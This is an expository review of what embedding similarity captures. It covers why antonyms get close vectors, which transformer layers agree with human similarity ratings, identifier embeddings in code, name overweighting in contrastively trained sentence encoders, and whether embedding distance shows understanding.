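Opposites scored near the bottom of the SimLex scale. "Shrink" and "grow" scored 0.23 out of 10, slightly less than the unrelated words "dirty" and "narrow" (0.30). "Smart" and "dumb" scored 0.60, while the synonyms "vanish" and "disappear" scored 9.80.

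The word vectors that Hill and colleagues tested, all learned from neighbouring words, correlated with these ratings at between 0.10 and 0.41. Every neural model they tried did worse on the 333 most strongly associated pairs than on the whole set. Agreement improved when a word's context was the words grammatically linked to it rather than the words nearby. This probably helps separate "coffee" from "cup", since people drink one and wash the other, but it does less to separate "hot" from "cold", which both describe water, weather and soup.

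### Why opposites are hard

*A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) uses "the water is hot" and "the water is cold" to illustrate the problem. Both adjectives fit the same frame, so a model that learns from context tends to give them similar vectors. Opposites usually have almost everything in common except the respect in which they are opposed. Some contexts do separate them, such as "Put on a coat, it's ___ outside", so training favors some separation between their vectors. But cosine similarity combines this one difference with everything the words share, so it can still be high.

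Synonyms also appear in different contexts. People say "couch potato" and "sofa bed", but rarely "sofa potato" or "couch bed". A model has to learn these habits to predict well, even though "couch" and "sofa" refer to the same furniture. The training loss doesn't distinguish differences in usage from differences in meaning, so two opposites can end up with more similar vectors than two synonyms.

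BERT has trouble recognizing synonyms even when the alternative is not an opposite. In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) describe a 2021 experiment in which Garcia took sentences such as "we're going to the airport by coach" and replaced "coach" with a synonym, "bus", and with a word that has a different meaning, "bicycle". Across many such examples, BERT's vector for the original word was closer to the synonym's in fewer than half of the cases, which is no better than chance. Older word vectors, which are the same in every sentence, were closer to the synonym's in more than half. All three words fit the sentence, and BERT mixes information from the same surrounding words into each vector, which may hide the differences between the words.

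Cao and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise six relations between words from their vectors. Words in one-way relations, such as "animal" to "dog", occupied fairly distinct regions. The models captured the properties of two-way relations, synonymy and antonymy, less well. Context contributed more than the word itself in the masked and diffusion models, but less in the next-token model. Cao and colleagues see the uneven results as possible evidence against the view that a word's meaning can be learned from its distribution alone.

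Cosine may also miss information that a model has. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, studied three next-token models: Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. In the middle layers, average cosines were nearly the same for synonyms and opposites, perhaps partly because raw cosines are high for most pairs in such models. They then trained a linear probe on short texts such as "Consider happy and sad together" to classify the relation between the two words as synonym, opposite, more general, more specific or unrelated. No word appeared in both the training and the test pairs. At the best layer of Llama 3.1, the probe recognised 98% of the opposites and 74% of the synonyms. In GPT-2 the figures were 73% and 54%.

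The probe had an advantage over cosine because it used an average of the states across a text containing both words, so the model could already compare them. For the cosines, Diera and Scherp left out sentences containing both words. Their results show that Llama 3.1 represents opposition when it reads the two words together, but not that opposition can be detected by comparing vectors computed separately, which is how most people use embeddings. Diera and Scherp didn't test encoders such as BERT.

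### Which layers agree with people

People's judgements of similarity also depend on the comparison they are making. A bishop is like a rook on a chessboard and like a rabbi in other settings. Chronis and Erk (2020), in *When is a bishop not like a rook?*, cite earlier research in which people judged "black" and "white" as dissimilar as possible when they saw only that pair, but more similar when they also saw "black" and "red". A single vector represents "bishop" the same way in every comparison, so Chronis and Erk gave each word several vectors.

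For each word, they drew up to 100 sentences from the British National Corpus and ran them through the smaller BERT with the word visible. At each of the 12 layers, they used k-means to sort the word's context states into clusters of similar uses. The average of each cluster served as one prototype of the word. They then took the similarity of two words to be the cosine between their closest prototypes:

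$$\text{sim}(w,w')=\max_{j,k}\cos\big(\pi_j(w),\pi_k(w')\big)$$

Here $\pi_j(w)$ is the $j$-th prototype of word $w$. People rated the similarity of "cat" and "lion" at 6.75. The predicted rating was 5.79 with one prototype per word and 6.33 with seven. The closest prototypes did not include the cluster for cats as pets or the one for lions as wild animals.

Chronis and Erk compared these similarities with several sets of human ratings. They numbered the layers from 0 to 11 and tried up to ten clusters per word. The best results were:

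| Ratings | Relation | Best layer | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999 | similarity | 8 | 0.608 |
| SimVerb-3500 | similarity | 7 | 0.531 |
| WordSim-353, similar pairs | similarity | 9 | 0.826 |
| WordSim-353, related pairs | relatedness | 11 | 0.665 |
| MEN | relatedness | 11 | 0.793 |
| YP-130 | relatedness | 11 | 0.715 |

Similarity ratings thus agreed best with layers 7 to 9, and relatedness ratings with the last layer. The similar pairs from WordSim-353 are weak evidence for this difference, because the last layer did almost as well on them (0.825). Hill and colleagues had already explained that this subset leaves out words that are related but not similar, so a pure measure of relatedness can score highly on it. The evidence for the middle layers comes mainly from SimLex-999 and SimVerb-3500.

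The last layer's advantage on relatedness is puzzling at first because that layer is closest to BERT's gap-filling predictions, which would seem to favour similarity. Chronis and Erk describe similar words as ones that can fill the same slot, such as "rug" and "carpet", and related words as ones that tend to follow each other, such as "car" and "gasoline". One possible explanation is that opposites such as "hot" and "cold" also fill the same slot. SimLex raters score such pairs low, while raters of relatedness score them high. If the last layer places words with the same predictive role close together, that would hurt its agreement with SimLex and help its agreement with relatedness ratings. Chronis and Erk suggest instead that the last layers are the most specialised for BERT's second training task, judging whether one passage follows another. Their results don't settle which explanation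 is right.

The pattern is different in next-token models. Liu, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them*, tested a 32-layer version of Llama 2 on whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. They classified the meanings as the same if the cosine between the word's two states exceeded a threshold. Random guessing would get 50% right, and people get about 80%.

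Llama 2 was most accurate at layer 11, with 63.6%. It is at a disadvantage because its vector for "bank" in "the bank of the river" is computed without the later word "river". When Liu and colleagues gave it each sentence twice and used the word's second occurrence, its best accuracy rose to 68.1%, at layer 8. BERT-large reached 71.0% at layer 22 of 24. These figures are for standardised vectors. Without standardisation, BERT-large reached 67.8%.

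The decline in Llama 2's higher layers fits what Voita and colleagues found in their small next-token model, where information about a word was gradually replaced by a prediction of the next one. Liu and colleagues recovered the meaning from higher layers by making Llama 2 predict it. Their prompt asked for the word's meaning in one word, and they took the state at the final colon, just before the answer. Accuracy reached 72.7%, at layer 21. They tested only one next-token model, and only in English.

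Liu and colleagues found that a layer near the top of BERT-large did best on their test, while Chronis and Erk found that middle layers were best for similarity. These findings are compatible because Liu and colleagues always compared two uses of the same word. A layer could therefore do well on their test while placing opposites such as "hot" and "cold" close together.

### Names in program code

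Program code provides a second test with generic names. Variable names don't affect how a program runs, but people choose informative ones to help readers. Software tools use vectors for those names to find bugs or suggest better names.

Wainakh, Rauf and Pradel (2019), in *IdBench*, asked 500 software developers about pairs of names, known as identifiers, from JavaScript programs. One survey asked how related two identifiers were and whether one could substitute for the other. Another showed a few lines of real code with an identifier blanked out and asked which of the two fitted best. If developers chose both about equally often, the pair got a high score for similarity in context. This second survey is close to a human version of masked prediction. After removing unreliable answers, the researchers had 167 to 291 pairs with direct ratings, depending on how strict they were. All scores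 run from 0 to 1:

| Identifiers | Related | Similar | Similar in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| substr, substring | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| count, total | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| setMinutes, setSeconds | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| setInterval, clearInterval | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| rows, columns | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.22 |

Wainakh and colleagues compared these scores with seven representations. Two were string distances, which compare only the identifiers' spelling. The other five were embeddings learned from 50,000 JavaScript files: two versions of word2vec, two of FastText (an extension of word2vec that also uses fragments of words), and one that learned from the code's grammatical structure.

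The best embedding, a version of FastText that predicts an identifier from its neighbours, correlated at up to 0.74 with relatedness ratings but at most 0.38 with similarity ratings. String distance reached 0.32 on similarity, higher than some of the learned embeddings. Spelling helps with pairs like "len" and "length" but not with "count" and "total".

In JavaScript, "setInterval" starts a repeating action and "clearInterval" stops it. Developers rated the pair's similarity at only 0.09, yet "clearInterval" was the nearest neighbour of "setInterval" in the embedding learned from code structure. It was also the third nearest in the best FastText model, though the shared spelling may have contributed there. In both embeddings, "minText" and "maxText" were nearest neighbours.

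The context scores suggest that opposites fit the same gap mainly when the surrounding code provides little information. Developers who could see several lines of code didn't treat "rows" and "columns" as interchangeable. A model that used those lines equally well would have different target distributions for many of the gaps, so training would favour different vectors for the two identifiers. Word2vec uses only a small window of neighbours and ignores their order. Wainakh and colleagues didn't test a BERT-type model, so their results don't show how much the wider context would help.

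### Learning from renamed variables

Another approach is to train on evidence that two names belong together. In *VarCLR*, Chen, Lacomis and colleagues (2021) collected 66,855 variable renamings from the edit histories of 568 C# projects. They used only edits of fewer than six lines, so that the surrounding code stayed much the same. Each renaming gave a pair of old and new names, such as "avg" and "mean".

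VarCLR's training brings the vectors of each pair together and pushes other names away, a method called contrastive learning. Write $u$ for the vector of an old name, $v$ for that of its replacement and $v'$ for the vectors of all the replacement names in the same batch of training examples. The loss for the pair is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(\cos(u,v)/\tau)}{\sum_{v'}\exp(\cos(u,v')/\tau)}$$

With $\tau=0.05$, as in VarCLR, small differences in cosine matter a lot. Suppose a batch has 32 pairs, and the old name has a cosine of 0.8 with its own replacement and 0.6 with each of the other 31. The fraction is then 0.64. If training lowers the other cosines to 0.4, it rises to 0.99. (The full loss also applies the same formula with old and new names exchanged.)

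The best version of VarCLR starts from CodeBERT, a BERT-type model for program code. Its correlation with developers' similarity ratings was 0.53 on the smallest version of IdBench and 0.51 on the largest, compared with 0.35 and 0.38 for the best earlier embedding. Agreement with their relatedness ratings also improved, from 0.72 to 0.79 on the smallest version, although VarCLR was not trained to capture relatedness.

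The renamed variables don't explain all of this gain. On the middle-sized version of IdBench, Chen and colleagues got a correlation of 0.43 just by averaging CodeBERT's input vectors for the pieces of each name, compared with 0.38 for FastText. Training these averages on the renamed pairs raised the correlation only to 0.45. When the whole CodeBERT network processed the name, the same training raised the correlation far more, from 0.13 to 0.53. Chen and colleagues suggest that the initial correlation was so low because CodeBERT was originally trained on whole programs rather than single names.

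Opposites remain a problem, though a smaller one. The five nearest neighbours of "setInterval" no longer include "clearInterval", but "maxText" is still the third-nearest neighbour of "minText". The loss pushes a name away from the others in its batch, but a random batch rarely contains its opposite.

Chen and colleagues count two names as similar "if they have the same meaning, or are *interchangeable*". Two names can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. Decompilers, programs that reconstruct source code from a compiled program, give variables generic names such as "a1" and "a2". A programmer could use either label for almost any variable, so the labels are interchangeable, but they don't mean the same thing. In one program, "a1" may hold a price and "a2" a date. If the training data contained many swaps between such labels, VarCLR would learn to place them close together,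 creating false semantic similarity, as with "Emily" and "Michael". Names with the same meaning may also not be interchangeable. In a function that already uses "total" for something else, renaming "count" to "total" could break the program.

Even a real renaming doesn't guarantee that the two names mean the same thing. A programmer may change "rows" to "columns" because "rows" was a mistake, and Chen and colleagues didn't filter out bug fixes. Training would treat these opposites as a matching pair. Spelling corrections are safer because the misspelled name was meant to be the same word. Renamed pairs are informative about meaning because programmers often rename a variable to make its name clearer, whereas a model filling a gap is trained only to predict a name that is likely to appear there.

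## What changes with another layer or another objective

VarCLR got better vectors for variable names by training on a different objective. People who only use a finished model can't change its objective, but they can take vectors from a different layer with no extra computation. Either change can alter which texts have similar vectors.

### Is the last layer the best one?

People usually take embeddings from the last layer. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) compared all the layers of several models on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a standard collection of tests for text vectors. In ten, a small classifier sorts texts, for example by emotion. Nine compare the closeness of two sentences' vectors with people's ratings of how similar the sentences are. The rest involve grouping texts, ranking them or spotting duplicates.

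The models included BERT, the next-token models Pythia and Llama 3, and Mamba, which predicts the next token but isn't a transformer. In nearly every task, some earlier layer did better than the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

Skean and colleagues attribute this to the last layer being specialised for its training objective. That fits what Voita and colleagues found in a small next-token model, where the top layer mostly held a prediction of the next word. A state that predicts what follows the final full stop of a film review may not help much in telling whether the reviewer liked the film.

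BERT changed less from layer to layer than the next-token models did. To measure this, Skean and colleagues looked at how widely the states of one text's tokens spread out at each layer. Write $p_i$ for the share of the states' total spread that lies along the $i$-th independent direction. The entropy is then

$$S=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

The entropy is 0 if all the states lie along one line and $\log k$ if they spread equally over $k$ directions. In the 410-million-parameter version of Pythia, it dropped sharply in the middle layers and then rose again. In BERT, it stayed high in every layer. Skean and colleagues suggest that a model that sees the whole text at once has less need to discard information in its middle layers.

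Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026), in *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, found a related difference in 31 models. They tracked the vectors' main directions of variation from layer to layer and found where this path turned most sharply. On average, the sharpest turn came 56% of the way through the layers in embedding models with a BERT-type encoder, 78% in ordinary next-token models, and 89% in embedding models built from next-token models. The sharpest turn marks where the vectors change most, which need not be where they are most useful.

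### Picking the winner afterwards

Comparing the last layer with the best of all the others is slightly biased against the last layer. Even if all layers were equally good, one of the others would usually score highest by chance.

*Unlocking Chemical Insights* (Pinto, 2025) tested five encoders for molecules on 22 tasks, such as predicting whether a drug is toxic or how well the body absorbs it. At least one intermediate layer beat the last one in 81% of the combinations of encoder and task. This is no evidence against the last layer, because chance alone would produce an average of 84%. The encoders have 12, 15, 5, 5 and 4 layers, so if every layer were equally likely to perform best, the last layer would do so in only 16% of combinations on average.

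The size of the gains is better evidence. They averaged 5.4% and reached 28.6%, although choosing the best layer by its test results inflates these figures too. MolFormer, which is trained to predict hidden parts of a molecule's written formula, had the largest average gain, 7.9%. When Pinto trained the encoders further for each task, an intermediate layer performed best in 71% of cases, with an average gain of 8.5% and a maximum of 40.8%. No single depth was best for every encoder and task.

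Luck is less likely to explain the results of Skean and colleagues, because they averaged each layer's score over 32 tasks. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) avoids the problem by choosing layers on separate data. It builds its vectors from the values that attention mixes instead of from the states. The best layer varied by task but usually fell within a narrow range, and the study settled on layers 20 to 27 for the 32-layer Llama 2. *ReverseEOL* (2026) reports that the last layer of three next-token models gave consistently worse results on sentence similarity than earlier layers. The second-to-last layer was usually the best or nearly the best.

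These results favour a later layer than the middle one. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) found the same in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, where they tested versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 along with two embedding models. Scores on classification, retrieval and sentence similarity rose through the early layers, weakened or stalled in the middle and recovered near the top. The best layer was among the last few, though not always the very last. The weak stretch, at 40–60% of the depth, is about where Skean and colleagues found the strongest vectors. The two studies may disagree because they used different models, but the disagreement means that the middle layer isn't a safe default.

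Users can also join the vectors from several layers. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (Batra, Gumber and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for picking layers that contain different information about a task. Joining four chosen layers improved on the last layer alone by an average of 2.5% in the smaller BERT and 17.7% in ModernBERT, a newer masked model with 22 layers. On MTOP, a task of sorting requests to a digital assistant by topic, BERT-large rose from 95.3% to 97.8% and ModernBERT from 78.1% to 94.5%.

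Joining ModernBERT's last four layers raised its score on MTOP only to 79.2%, while joining four layers picked at random raised it to 93.9%. Both give the classifier four times as many numbers as a single layer would, so some improvement is unsurprising in either case. Most of the gain therefore came from including layers well below the top, and it mattered little exactly which ones.

### When the last layer wins

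One of the models that Batra and colleagues tested, DeiT, had learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Its last layer alone did slightly better than three chosen layers on two tasks, scoring 98.6% against 98.4% on Mini-ImageNet and 93.7% against 93.5% on Stanford Dogs. The pictures in both tasks come from ImageNet, so the tasks were close to what DeiT had already learned. On Stanford Cars, where the task was to identify car models, the last layer scored 38.9% and the three chosen layers 58.0%. DeiT's specialisation thus seems to have harmed its last layer mainly where the new task differed from its training.

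The best layer depends on the model as well as the task. In *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think*, Zhang, Kam and colleagues (2026) compared the states of individual tokens to judge how well a text or image matches a query. They found useful information across a broad range of middle and late layers, and the best layer varied between models.

Image models complicate the explanation by specialisation. In four of the five that Skean and colleagues tested, accuracy rose up to the last layer. Two of these four, BEiT and MAE, learn by filling in hidden patches of a picture. BEiT makes its predictions from the encoder's last layer, while MAE uses a separate decoder. MAE-LM borrowed MAE's design for text. The fifth model, AIM, predicts the next patch and was most accurate in its middle layers. Skean and colleagues conclude that predicting what comes next causes the peak in the middle,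 but that doesn't explain why BERT, which fills in hidden words, also did better before its last layer.

### What a higher score measures

A better score on these tasks doesn't prove that a layer encodes meaning. A classifier can sort "set an alarm for six" by topic using little more than the word "alarm". A layer that keeps such words easy to find will score well, even if its vectors barely distinguish "Emily sued Michael" from "Michael sued Emily".

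Rizwan and colleagues tested this more directly with sets of three texts: an original $a$, a paraphrase $p$, and a distractor $d$ that shares most of the original's words but has a different meaning. They counted a success when the two texts with the same meaning were closer than either was to the distractor:

$$\text{dist}(a,p)<\min\{\text{dist}(a,d),\,\text{dist}(p,d)\}$$

Errors caused by shared words became less common in the later layers but never disappeared. They also remained in models that scored well on MTEB, especially when the distractor changed an attribute such as colour or who did what to whom.

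Such errors can affect how researchers evaluate other systems. BERTScore rates a summary by the cosines between its tokens' states and those of a reference text. Rizwan and colleagues used it to score real summaries and false ones, which reused many of a document's words without summarising it. In 64% of cases, the false summary scored at least as high as the real one.

### Training vectors to tell texts apart

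A sentence-embedding model gives a whole text one vector. Developers usually start with a pretrained language model and train it further on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it, a headline and its article, or a sentence and its paraphrase. As in VarCLR, training moves the two vectors of each pair closer together and away from the vectors of other texts, called negatives, which are often the rest of the batch.

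The usual loss, as Zhang and colleagues give it, has the same form as VarCLR's, but it pairs a query with its matching text instead of an old name with a new one. Training lowers this loss by raising the matching text's share of the softmax over cosine similarities.

The loss pushes hardest on negatives that are already close to the query. Suppose $\tau$ is again 0.05, and the matching text has a cosine of 0.8 with the query, one negative has 0.75, and 30 others have 0.2 each. The matching text's share is 0.73, the close negative's is 0.27, and the other 30 total about 0.0001. The push on each negative is proportional to its share, so nearly all of it falls on the close one.

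Suppose the query is "When did Emily Carter open her bakery?" and the matching passage mentions Emily Carter. A random batch is unlikely to contain another passage about her, so the name alone is enough to identify the matching passage. The loss could penalize the model for relying on her name only if the batch also included a passage about something else she did.

Kurita, Kobayashi and colleagues found that contrastive training gives more weight to informative words (*Contrastive Learning-based Sentence Encoders Implicitly Weight Informative Words*, 2023). One of their measures is self-information, $-\log_2 p(w)$, where $p(w)$ is the word's frequency. A first name that makes up one token in 100,000 has 16.6 bits of self-information, while "the", which makes up roughly one in 20, has about 4.3. Most names are rare, so contrastive training should give them a large weight.

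The results of Rizwan and colleagues fit this account. In one set of tests, they used short statements about named people and things, with distractors that changed mainly the name. Ordinary next-token models often placed the distractor too close to the original, while the two contrastively trained models, one of them built on Gemma 3, almost never did. The contrastively trained models did much worse on descriptions in which only an attribute or a relation changed. Rizwan and colleagues suggest that contrastive training tends to make models rely on the easiest available difference between texts, which is often a name.

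Zhang and colleagues found a similar weakness in a test with images. Each image showed 25 codes, each beside a coloured shape, and the wrong image contained the same codes and shapes in different pairings. Using the single vector from a Qwen3 embedding model gave the right image only 31.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Matching individual states from the same layer raised this to 56.8%. The layer therefore contained some information about which code went with which shape, but this information was hard to recover from the single vector that people normally compare.

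### The same name or the same story?

A model that relies on names will do well when the right match contains the same name and badly when it doesn't. Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025), in *What is in a name?*, tested 19 embedding models on the second case. They began with three very short stories. In the first, Alejandro examines an injured bird and feeds it. The second is a retelling in which Jelani does the same. In the third, Alejandro tracks the injured bird and eats it.

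Eighteen of the models placed the story about Alejandro feeding the bird closer to the story in which he eats it than to the retelling about Jelani. In all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small and widely used model, its cosine was 0.853 with the eating story and 0.660 with the retelling. Only Google's Gemini embedding model placed the retelling closer, with a cosine of 0.864, compared with 0.848 for the eating story.

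The example doesn't isolate the effect of the name, because the retelling also replaces "injured" with "wounded", "examined" with "inspected" and "food" with "a meal". The story with the contrary plot keeps "injured bird" and "food". Some of the difference may therefore come from the other shared words.

Manchanda and Shivaswamy ran a cleaner test that changed only the names of people and countries. They made 20 versions of each film and book summary, consistently replacing every name with one drawn at random from a long international list. For each summary, they averaged the cosines of all 190 pairs. On the film plots, the averages ranged from 0.681 for msmarco-distilbert-cos-v5, a search model, to 0.950 for gte-base.

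The replacements weren't entirely neutral. The procedure didn't match names to pronouns, so a character called Priya might be "he" in the next sentence. Changing the country can also make a plot less plausible. But the effect remained when only people's names changed. On book summaries that mentioned no places, all-mpnet-base-v2 averaged 0.796 with names from around the world and 0.842 with names from Spain alone.

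Names also carry information about where people come from, which can affect the vectors. Manchanda and Shivaswamy put 20 names into a short text about a doctor who realises that a patient is an old school friend. In one multilingual model, the cosine similarity between the "Vishwanathan" and "Yashraj" versions was 0.87, compared with 0.64 between the "Timothy" and "Luis" versions.

### Why 0.95 can be as bad as 0.75

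A raw cosine means little without the model's typical cosine for unrelated texts, so the film results don't by themselves show that gte-base nearly ignores names. Suppose unrelated texts typically have a cosine of 0.80 in one model and 0.05 in another. A cosine of 0.95 in the first model is then three quarters of the way from unrelated to identical, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.76 in the second.

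As a baseline, Manchanda and Shivaswamy changed as many ordinary words in the book plots as there were names of people and countries, and compared the result with the original plot. The last column below shows the drop in similarity from 1 caused by changing names, divided by the drop caused by changing other words.

| Model | Names changed | Other words changed | Ratio of drops |
|---|---|---|---|
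| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.693 | 0.960 | 7.7 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.795 | 0.969 | 6.6 |
| Gemini | 0.890 | 0.987 | 8.5 |
| gte-base | 0.952 | 0.991 | 5.3 |

Across the 18 models with both figures, changing names caused a drop between five and ten times as large as changing other words. The drop for gte-base was small only because everything moves its cosines less. (The comparison may exaggerate the effect of names somewhat, since a name can recur many times in a plot and the procedure changed every mention.)

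Another test avoids the problem of scale because it depends only on which pairs are closer. Manchanda and Shivaswamy wrote 50 sets of three paragraphs, each with an original, a retelling with new names, and a misleading paragraph that keeps the original names but changes the meaning. In one set, the Ganga and Yamuna are rivers in the original and sisters in the misleading paragraph. The score, called AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen retelling is closer to its original than a randomly chosen misleading paragraph is to its own, so guessing gives 0.5.

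| Model | Original names | Same names in all three | Names removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.056 | 0.841 | 0.845 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.114 | 0.977 | 0.980 |
| Gemini | 0.584 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| gte-base | 0.208 | 0.913 | 0.927 |

With the original names, 18 of the 19 models did worse than guessing, including gte-base. When all three paragraphs used the same names, every model scored at least 0.77. The models could therefore distinguish the plots, but the names usually had a larger effect. Gemini did best even though its ratio in the earlier table was the highest of the four. The order of the pairs depends on how the effect of changing the names compares with the effect of changing the plot, and replacing a few words doesn't approximate a change of plot well.

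These paragraphs were designed to mislead, so the scores don't show how often names cause errors in ordinary use. The scores alone also don't show that contrastive training is responsible, because Manchanda and Shivaswamy tested only finished embedding models. The best evidence for that link is the difference Rizwan and colleagues found between ordinary language models and contrastively trained ones.

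### Removing names, and when to keep them

Manchanda and Shivaswamy addressed this by deleting the names before computing the vectors. They asked a language model to remove the names of people, places and organisations but keep pronouns and landmarks such as the Eiffel Tower. This requires no retraining, and two texts that differ only in the deleted names then get the same vector. On the 50 sets of paragraphs, deleting the names raised the scores of all 19 models to between 0.797 and 0.996.

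Removing names helped less on texts that were not designed to mislead. Manchanda and Shivaswamy tested this on 608 sentence pairs, each with at least one person's name, from a Microsoft dataset for testing paraphrase recognition. All 19 models improved, but only modestly. The AUC of gte-base rose from 0.742 to 0.797, and Gemini's from 0.828 to 0.829.

On a third task, removing names sometimes made results worse. Manchanda and Shivaswamy rated machine-written summaries by their closeness to human ones and compared these ratings with people's ratings. Removing names improved the rank correlation for 17 models, for example from 0.245 to 0.327 for all-distilroberta-v1. The rank correlation fell from 0.359 to 0.322 for voyage-3-lite and from 0.351 to 0.338 for gte-large. The Pearson correlation fell for five models. One possible reason for the declines is that a summary can name the wrong person,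 and deleting the names hides the mistake.

Deletion also removes information about who did what. "Emily sued Michael. Emily won" and "Emily sued Michael. Michael won" become identical. Replacing each name with a label such as CHAR_A would preserve the difference, because the winner would be CHAR_A in one text and CHAR_B in the other. Manchanda and Shivaswamy tried such labels on ten of their sets. Deletion usually scored slightly higher, and the choice of label affected the vectors, but ten sets are too few to settle which method is better. None of the examples they print depends on tracking who did what.

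Whether a name should count toward similarity depends on what the user is looking for. Manchanda and Shivaswamy give the example of an article about Albert Einstein, where replacing or removing the name would make little sense. In a made-up story, it may hardly matter whether the hero is James or Michael. Someone searching court records for Emily's conviction needs her name to count, but someone looking for similar fraud cases doesn't need it to.

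Sentence models overweight names, which is almost the reverse of the error that masked prediction encourages. Masked prediction tends to give generic names similar vectors at a hidden position, because nearly all of them fit the same gaps. Contrastive training gives names more weight, even when the user cares only about the plot, because a name often identifies the right match in a batch of texts. People call both kinds of vector embeddings, so predicting which error to expect requires knowing what the model was trained to do.

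## What embedding distance can show about understanding

When embedding distances agree with human judgements of meaning, it is tempting to conclude that the model understands the texts. The reasoning has four steps:

1. A model gives texts A and B nearby vectors.
2. People judge A and B to be alike in meaning.
3. So the model represents their likeness in meaning.
4. So the model understands A and B, at least to some degree.

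Researchers can check claims 1 and 2 by measurement. Claims 3 and 4 are inferences, and each needs something that the measurements don't supply.

### Two missing pieces

"Sofa" and "couch" may have nearby vectors because a model represents what they mean, or because the same words tend to surround both. Agreement with human similarity ratings fits both explanations, since words with the same meaning usually appear in similar contexts too. Showing that the model represents meaning requires testing words that are similar in meaning but not in context, or in context but not in meaning.

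Board games provide comparable cases, with the advantage that researchers know exactly which position each sequence of moves leads to. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained five kinds of network to predict the next move in Othello. Two different boards can allow the same legal moves, much as the fraud and prize gaps allow the same names. The researchers gave boards random labels, 0 or 1, trained a copy of the network further on 100 labelled examples, and had it predict labels for other positions. They did this 100 times with new random labels. If a network keeps giving two boards the same label, whatever the labelling, it is not distinguishing between them.

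The transformer scored 0.625 at separating boards with different legal moves and only 0.458 at separating different boards with the same legal moves. The other four networks showed the same pattern. When a network trained to reconstruct the whole board got it wrong, the board it produced often still had the correct set of legal moves. These results fit the explanation by predictive role, but they don't rule out other causes. Boards that allow the same moves probably also have more pieces in common, so the networks may confuse them partly for that reason.

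Even if a model represents similarity in meaning, concluding that it understands anything takes a further premise. A printed thesaurus lists "sofa" beside "couch" because the words mean the same thing, and nobody thinks the book understands them. The premise has to specify what understanding requires, such as using the representation to draw correct inferences or answer questions. Researchers disagree about these requirements. In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

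In *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, Grindrod (2024) explicitly assumes that language models interpret the sentences they receive by assigning a context state to each word, and admits that this is controversial. As a weaker alternative, Grindrod suggests treating a language model as a scientific model of an interpreter. Thomas Schelling's model showed how certain preferences could produce housing segregation, without explaining why any particular city is segregated. Similarly, embeddings could show how a system might handle meaning even if the system understands nothing.

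### A store of word meanings

Philosophers disagree about how much meaning a word brings to a sentence. Some think that words have rich standing meanings, which context adjusts. Others think that a word has only a minimal core of meaning, which context fills out. The most radical view, which François Recanati labelled "meaning eliminativism", is that speakers could work out what an utterance means without separately storing information about what each word means.

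Grindrod and Grindrod grouped RoBERTa's token vectors to test whether something like eliminativism is true of language models, with attention supplying meaning that the vectors themselves lack. They found that the clusters brought together words such as "horrible" and "terrible", and concluded that the model has something like a store of word meanings. The vectors could plausibly have been placeholders, or have held only grammar and spelling, because each has only 768 numbers, while the rest of the network has tens of millions of parameters. Grindrod and Grindrod stipulate that the model understands in some sense and ask what that understanding consists of, so they don't offer the clusters as proof that it understands.

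They also acknowledge that the line between meaning and fact is blurred. "Trump", "Obama" and "Putin" all refer to political figures, but this similarity is arguably a fact about the world and not part of what the names mean. They make a similar point about a cluster of sports teams.

The clusters may show only that the model has learned which words fit where. Grammar and spelling don't fully explain the clusters, but that doesn't rule out this possibility, because a word's predictive role includes much more than either. For example, "horrible" and "terrible" both fit before "accident", "mistake" and "smell", and a model that learned only such facts would also put them together. The clusters are therefore good evidence against the placeholder hypothesis, but weaker evidence that the model stores meaning.

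RoBERTa's design strengthens the objection. It uses the same embedding table to read tokens and to score candidates for a gap, so scoring alone would pull together the vectors of tokens that fit the same gaps. The clusters could appear even if the encoder used the vectors as little more than labels when reading. Repeating the study on the input vectors of a model with separate input and output tables would remove this difficulty.

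### If meaning is use

Someone who takes the clusters as evidence of understanding can reply that where a word fits is part of its meaning, or even all of it. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, defend a similar view called conceptual role theory, which holds that a concept's meaning lies mainly in its relations to other concepts. Their example is the postage stamp. A country could have stamps that are made of clear glass, too small to see, larger than a house, or recorded only online. All of these would share a role in paying for mail delivery. On this view, a model that assigns high probability to people affixing stamps to letters so that the letters can be delivered has learned part of what "stamp" means.

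If this is right, embedding distances are relevant to meaning, because they are one way a model's internal states relate to each other. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that Piantadosi and Hill cite the agreement between these distances and human similarity ratings to support their view. It adds that conceptual role traditionally also involves inferences between concepts and the ways concepts combine.

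Cosine is a poor measure of these relations. "Emily is a judge" implies "Emily is a person", but not the reverse, whereas the cosine between two vectors is the same in both directions. "The soup is hot" rules out "the soup is cold", yet the vectors for "hot" and "cold" may be close. The vectors might still contain what a model needs for these inferences, but a single distance can't show that they do. So even someone who accepts conceptual role theory has reason not to equate closeness with shared meaning.

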